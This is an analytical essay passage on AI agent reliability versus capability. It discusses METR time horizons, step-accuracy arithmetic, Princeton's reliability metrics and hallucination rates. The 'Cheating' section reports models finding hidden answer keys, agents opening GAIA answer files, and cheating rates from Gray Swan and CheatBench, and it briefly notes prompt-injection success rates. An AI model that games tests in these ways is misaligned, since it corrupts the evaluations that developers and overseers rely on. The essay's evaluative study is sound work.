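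The formula is therefore too optimistic about an agent whose errors lead to more errors, and too pessimistic about one that corrects itself. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99% but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an unrepaired mistake. The agent still makes mistakes at the same rate, but it can finish jobs about ten times as long as before, the same gain it would get from raising its step accuracy to 99.9%.

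### Two thousand steps of one skill

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words all at once, and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The longest was 2,176 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models could not get beyond six words.

The formula implies about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude 4 Sonnet, or step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%. Hardly any ordinary test could detect a difference that small, but it allowed GPT-5 to handle a list five times as long.

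All 2,176 steps, however, require the same narrow skill, and a spreadsheet could add a list of any length without an error. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, a model that went from 432 words to 2,176 would be better at one task but no more general. Sinha and colleagues accept that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be good. But they also found that errors led to more errors in more realistic tests, including one that involves shopping on a website.

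The compounding argument is most convincing for a job that combines many different skills, all of which the agent already has. An agent that can search a database, write a query and draft an email, each with 99% accuracy, may still be unable to run a week-long customer survey because errors build up over its many steps. If its accuracy on each step rose to 99.99%, it might run the survey without learning a new skill, and most people would say it could now do something new. Arithmetic alone cannot show whether this happens in practice.

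### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit, measures how AI does on longer and more varied work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI would succeed at a given rate. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model may need far less time, because the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

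The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do them, and takes the average time of those who succeed. An agent then makes several attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve, which one can write as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

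Here *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in the denominator is 1 and the success rate is one half. A larger *β* means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit each model's passes and fails. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so a model with a low *β* can have a long 50% horizon but a short 80% horizon.

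The 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023.

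Sinha and colleagues point out that exponential growth of this kind needs only shrinking gains in step accuracy. By their formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-step task has to raise its step accuracy from 50% to 71% to have the same chance on two steps, then to 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. But METR's chart does not show that better step accuracy caused the growth. METR excludes jobs like the long addition because many people could split them up and work at the same time. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A model may fail at this because it makes a mistake on one of many steps, or because it is bad at debugging.

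### How exact the horizons are

The latest horizon estimates are very rough. Lee reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

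The rate of growth is much less uncertain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

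Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Cheating by models has also made some measurements unusable.

METR published new results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research, and they add in their full title that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models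 were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

### Testing a constant failure rate

If agents fail mainly through slips, their results should resemble radioactive decay. This is the philosopher Toby Ord's half-life argument. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and it determines every other horizon. In particular,

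80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × 50% horizon

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with figures for four models. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figures for both models predate METR's larger set of tasks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

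| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Actual 80% horizon | Actual 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 70 min | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 5 h | 4 h | 25% |

All four are below a third, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by a wide margin. These models failed at short tasks more often than their success at long ones would suggest. For example, METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies that it fails at about 5% of six-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 12 hours, it would fail at about 0.6%.

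Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the method used to estimate them. A few failures at very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, about a quarter of the 50% figure. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. After a rough correction for them, the 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and the 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes, or 17% as long.

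METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about 30% of its 50% horizon, almost what Ord's argument predicts. The horizons alone therefore count against a constant failure rate but don't rule it out.

Two other results make it less plausible. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. If the failure rate were constant, AIs should make 15 times as many fatal errors on a 30-minute task as on a two-minute one. Fithian's result also means that extending the horizon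 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If failures came at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the agents would have completed about 21% of the longer tasks. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% that squaring gives. The agents did worse on longer tasks, but the drop was much smaller than a constant failure rate would produce.

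### Slips and missing abilities

An agent that lacks one ability could have a long 50% horizon but a very short 80% horizon. Suppose an agent cannot read diagrams, and a fifth of tasks at every length require reading one. The agent will fail those tasks even if they take a person two minutes, so its 80% horizon will be very short. It may still complete enough of the ten-hour tasks without diagrams to have a long 50% horizon.

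One can tell slips from missing abilities by giving an agent the same task several times. An agent that lacks a necessary ability should fail every time, while one that only slips should sometimes succeed. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

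METR runs each task six times, and GPT-5 got the same result all six times on two thirds of the tasks. Slips alone would produce far fewer such tasks. If GPT-5 had an even chance of passing each attempt, it would pass all six on one task in 64 and fail all six on another one in 64, so only about 3% of tasks would have the same result every time.

If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, about two thirds of its failures in this range were on tasks it never solved. Eliminating every failure on the mixed tasks would then have raised its success rate from 50% to 67%. To exceed 67%, it would have had to solve tasks it had failed every time.

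The same pattern limits how much an employer can gain by letting an agent retry failed tasks. Suppose a program can check each attempt, as it can for much software. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would complete 97% of the tasks within five attempts. With GPT-5's pattern, it would complete about 66%, because it would keep failing the same third.

GPT-5 may have been able to do some of the tasks it never solved. If it had a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would still fail six times in a row more than half the time. Its chance might be that low on a task with an unusually large number of delicate steps, even if it could do every one of them. Some of the constant failures may therefore come from errors on steps GPT-5 can do, and better step accuracy would help with those. But this can't easily explain the third of tasks that GPT-5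 always solved, which took people about as long as the ones it never solved.

METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor gives a rare view of both kinds of gain at once. On six public tasks where Opus 4.5 had not been perfect, these were the success rates:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Research question ("which does worse") | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
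| Training a small chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Running a model on coding problems | 25% | 100% |
| Small study of how models scale | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing part of a model | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 had sometimes succeeded on the last three tasks, so Opus 4.6's gain there was mostly in reliability. On the second and third, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 nearly always did, which looks more like a new ability. Six tasks are too few to say which kind of gain matters more, but they had a large effect on the headline result. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would have been 7 hours 11 minutes instead of almost 12 hours. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

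The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varies with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this variation, but if the agents failed mostly through random slips, their success rates would not usually differ this much between kinds of work.

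METR's November tests include a more extreme case. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Higher step accuracy might make the designs tidier, but it would not make them useful if the models cannot judge what is worth testing.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

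Gary Marcus objects to the headline figure because succeeding half the time doesn't show that a system can work dependably. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and it responds to requests for a stricter standard by saying that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. It therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way.

METR's measurements are good evidence against the claim that dependable work is not improving. From GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew about sevenfold and the 80% horizon almost tenfold. But the two do not always grow together. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon went from 25 minutes to 27. A company that needed an 80% success rate would have noticed little progress during those months.

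Although the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at similar rates, the 80% horizon is still much shorter. For Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, and a tenfold increase takes more than three doublings. At one doubling every four months, dependable work in Marcus's sense would be more than a year behind the 50% horizon, even if "dependable" only means succeeding 80% of the time.

Nobody has a good estimate of the 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it would be about ten minutes if the failure rate were constant, but about 20 seconds if METR's own curve is extended that far. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, even though both start from the same 12 hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

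Horizons at work are shorter still. Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's trend to the latest models are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. One reason is that METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three to explain. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite right answer, while an agent in an office may first have to work out what its user wants.

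## The case that reliability is separate from capability

Step accuracy largely determines how long a job an agent can finish, but because it is an average, an employer cannot tell from it which jobs will fail, whether a request that failed today will fail again tomorrow, or how much damage a failure will do. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore measured these separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models and concluded that two years of rapid growth in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. If capability and reliability really are separate, a company should also be able to make a system more reliable without making it more capable.

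### Measures from aviation and nuclear engineering

The team took its approach from industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control use different methods but share the same four concerns. The table gives an example of each concern and the team's main measure of it for AI agents.

| Dimension | Example from engineering | Main measure for an AI agent |
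|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight-critical software must run the same way every time | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Aviation sensors must pass tests at extreme temperatures | Accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

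As before, *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task. The agent's stated confidence is *c*, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The consistency score also depends on whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores.

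The predictability formula, the Brier score, rewards both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell successes from failures. To measure discrimination, the team pairs each task the agent solved with each task it failed and counts how often the agent was more confident about the one it solved. Random confidence would score about 0.5.

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.79, on the scale where 1 is perfect. If it stated 95% on the tasks it solved and 30% on those it failed, its score would be 0.97, and its owner could send the doubtful cases to a person.

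### Two agents with 60% accuracy

The two agents with 80% accuracy described earlier scored 1 and 0.36 for consistency. The gap is wider at 60% accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 still scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

If each agent attempts every task five times, the steady agent solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the erratic agent solves about 99 tasks at least once but only about 8 all five times.

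An airline would prefer the steady agent for issuing refunds without supervision. A mathematician with a proof checker would prefer the erratic one, because the checker would discard its failures and leave 99 solved problems. The erratic agent also handles a wider range of tasks. If an engineer made it steady by restricting it to 60 tasks, its consistency would rise from 0.04 to 1, but it would become less general.

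### How the team tested the models

The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which may need to browse the web, run code or read a spreadsheet to answer them. People typically get more than 90% right. The team used only the airline part of τ-bench, in which a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

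OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways to imitate hurried users who make typos and abbreviate. In other runs, they changed the names and date formats in the agent's data, or simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of its tool calls.

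After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model then checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

### What improved and what did not

The team publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about four months apart, shows which parts of reliability improved. Their GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and their τ-bench scores come from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages.

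| Measure | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
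| Share of tasks with no violation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.72** | **0.79** | **0.81** | **0.89** |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly, but it was barely more consistent and slightly worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures. More than half of its gain in overall reliability on GAIA came from handling faulty tools better.

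Consistency was weak throughout. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and their costs on GAIA varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior varies more.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and sometimes got worse. The most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA, at 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57, while the least accurate, at 12.9%, scored 0.73. On τ-bench, most models would have gained no more accuracy by skipping their lowest-confidence tasks than by skipping tasks at random.

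Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He paid full price to fly to a family funeral, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages. A chatbot that was wrong just as often but could flag its doubtful answers might have sent him to a member of staff.

Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but some were sensitive to wording. On GAIA, rewording the questions cut one agent's accuracy by about a third but did not lower another's. The fault test may have been too easy, which could explain why some agents handled server errors better than rewording. In the team's published pseudocode, the software that simulates a fault also retries the call up to three times. If the tests ran that way, only about 2% of calls would have ended in an error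 the agent had to handle.

Safety improved too. Averaged over both benchmarks, the share of tasks with no violation ranged from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Safety barely changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, so the improvement is clearer across the full range of models than between successive releases.

### How large the gap is

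The gap between accuracy and reliability is partly due to how the team defined reliability. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they designed the reliability measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. They write that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about the nature of its failures.

Traditional reliability engineering does not separate reliability from capability. It defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, so an agent that fails less often is more reliable by definition. Rabanser and colleagues argue that researchers cannot yet apply this definition to AI agents because they have not agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of requests an agent will meet. That is a fair reason to measure something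 else. But anyone who uses "reliable" in the everyday sense, to mean that something usually works, should not conclude that agents' reliability has barely improved.

The two scales also exaggerate the contrast, because accuracy started low while robustness, a third of the reliability score, was already near its maximum for most models. It is fairer to compare how much each score's shortfall has shrunk. The most reliable agent fails 70% less often than the least reliable one, and its overall reliability score is 58% closer to a perfect 1, so reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less than in the raw scores.

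The finding about smaller models needs a similar correction, because the consistency formula favours agents that nearly always fail. For an agent with average accuracy *a*, consistency cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)². The least accurate agent on GAIA therefore could not have scored below 0.55, while GPT-5.5 could have scored as low as 0.07. The least accurate agent actually scored 0.84, the same as the three most reliable agents on GAIA. Measured as a share of the distance from each agent's minimum to 1, its score was 64%, compared with 76% to 81% for those three. But GPT-5.5's was only 57%, so the finding is still somewhat surprising after the correction.

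Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because some results would be lopsided by chance.

The original formula for this measure gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, even four successes and one failure, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Readers found the error, and the final version of the paper uses the formula given here. The Princeton team reports that the general pattern held after the correction and for newer models.

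### Would a capable enough system be reliable anyway?

Some people think measuring reliability is redundant because a capable enough system will be reliable anyway. A model that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and a confidence of 100% is correct for every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, models with the same score can differ in the way the steady and erratic agents do. Engineers can fix the steady agent's failures more easily because they recur on the same tasks.

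The reply is right that accuracy and reliability are different properties, but it overstates how long the difference lasts. The minimum consistency score rises quickly with accuracy:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

At 60% accuracy, the steady and erratic agents differ in consistency by almost as much as the scale allows. No agent can be very inconsistent at 99%, so the objection is largely right well before accuracy reaches 100%.

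Whether the remaining failures matter depends on the work. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes job needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unpredictable failures to stop being a problem. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a day would have 100 failures a day at 99% accuracy, and one every ten days at 99.999%. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate far more failures.

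Robustness gives the team's side a better argument. A model could answer every question on a fixed benchmark correctly and still fail when a user words the same questions differently. One could object that such a model was never as capable as its score suggested, but this counts robustness as part of capability, which makes the objection true by definition.

In practice, capability and reliability tend to rise together. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, although for consistency of outcomes alone it is only about 0.43. The parts of reliability have also improved at very different rates.

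The study's two benchmarks are too narrow a sample of what agents do to show how far this pattern extends. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. When the team removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved for almost all the agents, because those tasks had penalised some of them for being confident in correct answers.

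The team also used only one harness for each benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness raised one model's score by more than 37 percentage points, and reliability could depend just as much on the harness. An early version of the GAIA harness lacked a piece of software, so agents failed every task with an Excel file. The team fixed that fault, but GPT-5.2's poor score for coping with tool errors could still partly reflect how the harness handled those errors.

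The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but much weaker evidence about how far they will diverge in later models. Rabanser and colleagues consider reliability one of several barriers to AGI, and leave open whether general improvements in training will remove it or each part of reliability will need its own painstaking work. If the trend in their early results continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

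### Why scoring rewards guessing

A model's reliability can change while its ability stays the same, which shows more directly that the two are separate. For example, a model can become more reliable by declining to answer questions instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in the paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination, explain why models seldom do so. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a small chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, so developers who train or select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

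Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. At first it guesses on 30 and declines to answer 10. Its developer then gets it to guess on only 5.

| | Guesses often | Guesses rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 60 | 60 |
| Lucky guesses | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 4 |
| Declined | 10 | 35 |
| Score for right answers only | 66 | 61 |
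| Score with one point off for each wrong answer | 42 | 57 |

The model's knowledge is unchanged, but its wrong answers have fallen from 24 to 4. On an ordinary benchmark it looks slightly worse, because it no longer makes five lucky guesses. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of three points would raise that threshold to 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in the instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

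*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* takes a similar view of declining to answer. The survey counts it as reliable behaviour and a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. It also counts a right answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, so an evaluator who followed it would give no credit for lucky guesses.

As with OpenAI's newer model, this works only if the model can to some extent identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. If training had to teach it to do that, the model gained a new ability, which Morris and colleagues count toward generality. If the model could already do it but guessed anyway, training changed only its policy on when to answer.

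### Leading models differ widely in how often they guess

Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model does not get right. The rate for the model in the example would fall from 71% (24 of 34) to 10% (4 of 39).

In results the firm published in October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their maximum reasoning settings. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are all leading models, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain Astra's high rate. Differences in how the companies train their models to handle uncertainty seem more likely to explain it.

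A low rate does not mean few errors or much knowledge. A model that got 90 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on 6 of the other 10 would have a rate of 60%. One that got only 10 right and guessed wrongly on 9 of the other 90 would have a rate of 10%, despite making more errors and knowing far less.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more right answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that the earlier models would have avoided. People who checked the answers often missed these errors. The larger models still failed some easy questions while solving harder ones, so users could not find a level of difficulty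 below which they could rely on the answers.

The title describes only the models of that period. By 2025, OpenAI had a model that declined to answer about half the questions on SimpleQA, and Gemini 4 Argon now guesses very rarely. But Astra's 59% shows that a company can still produce an extremely capable model that usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

### Cheating

An agent can also fail by cheating, for example by finding a hidden answer key instead of doing the task. Cheating makes a system less trustworthy even if it gets the same result every time. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of cheating in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini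 3.8 Flash.

Astra therefore had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests and the highest of the four guessing rates from Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed least, also did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that they succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time. A company that chose a model based on one of these tests could easily get one that does badly on another.

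Rankings can change even between two tests of cheating. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety released the CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Opus 5.5 cheated more than twice as often as in Gray Swan's tests, yet it ranked as the most honest model in this one. These rates depend heavily on the temptations testers provide, so neither test gives a general probability that a model will cheat at work.

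Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA harness, it found that agents could open a file containing the right answers, and that some had visited websites with copies of the benchmark. After the team closed these routes, an agent that had relied on them would score lower on accuracy, even though its ability to do the tasks honestly had not changed.

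Developers can sometimes reduce a model's cheating without retraining it. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively. An agent that cheats less after such an instruction is more trustworthy, but its underlying abilities have not changed.

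## Whether a gain in one area predicts gains in others

A lower hallucination rate is a sign of growing generality only if models that improve on hallucination also tend to improve in other areas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas expects many abilities to arrive together because language connects them, while François Chollet thinks a developer can give a model one skill without improving its others. This dispute predates chatbots, but researchers can now test parts of it by comparing hundreds of models, or by training one model on a single subject and seeing what else changes.

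### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that AI researchers treated their early successes as first steps toward their goal without knowing whether further steps could reach it. He called this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, explains that anyone who calls something a first step has already assumed that the last step will succeed. Climbing a hill, for example, is no reason to think that climbing further will reach the sky.

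In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the assumption that progress on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of a revolution, IBM described its Watson system in similar terms, and the language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell also repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's remark that such claims are like crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress toward a moon landing.

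The argument has three premises. First, a machine can master a task with a method that works only for that task. Second, general intelligence needs something more, which Dreyfus and Mitchell both identify as common sense. Third, success at the task does not show that the method will produce common sense. If all three hold, improvement at a narrow task is not by itself a reason to think that general AI is closer.

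Mitchell had good evidence for the first premise. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that produce the right answer for the wrong reason and then fail on unfamiliar cases. Programs had outscored people on benchmarks named after reading comprehension or language understanding but were still far from matching people at either skill. Getting machines to apply what they had learned to new situations was still an open problem with its own subfield.

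The argument is a sound warning about inference, but it does not show that any particular step leads nowhere. The monkey was a few metres nearer the moon, and its method failed because trees are too short, which one can learn only by examining trees. Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or even that it was possible. That claim depends on the evidence, which has changed a great deal since 2012.

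### What language models did to the argument

GPT-3 is now the weakest example on Mitchell's list. OpenAI trained it on one task, predicting the next word, and its successors learned to write code, solve Olympiad problems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. They also needed other kinds of training, but they built on the same approach. Calling GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence in 2020 was much closer to the truth than saying the same of Deep Blue had been.

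However, next-word prediction is a single task only in the sense that it has a single score. The training text covers almost everything people write about, so a model that learns to predict it gets practice in many subjects at once. That makes language models a poor test of whether skill in one subject spreads to another. They do show that one method can lead from early, limited success to great breadth. Whether a gain on one benchmark will carry over to the next is a separate question, and correlations between scores on different tests are a natural place to start.

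### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since at least 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis estimates how much of such a pattern one hidden quantity could explain.

Ilić and Gignac applied it to 591 language models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Three of the tests are enough to show how the method works.

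| Pair of tests | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics and arithmetic word problems | 0.80 |
| Advanced mathematics and European history | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic word problems and European history | 0.68 |

Suppose that one general factor lies behind all three tests and that they have nothing else in common. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and

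correlation between two tests = loading of the first × loading of the second

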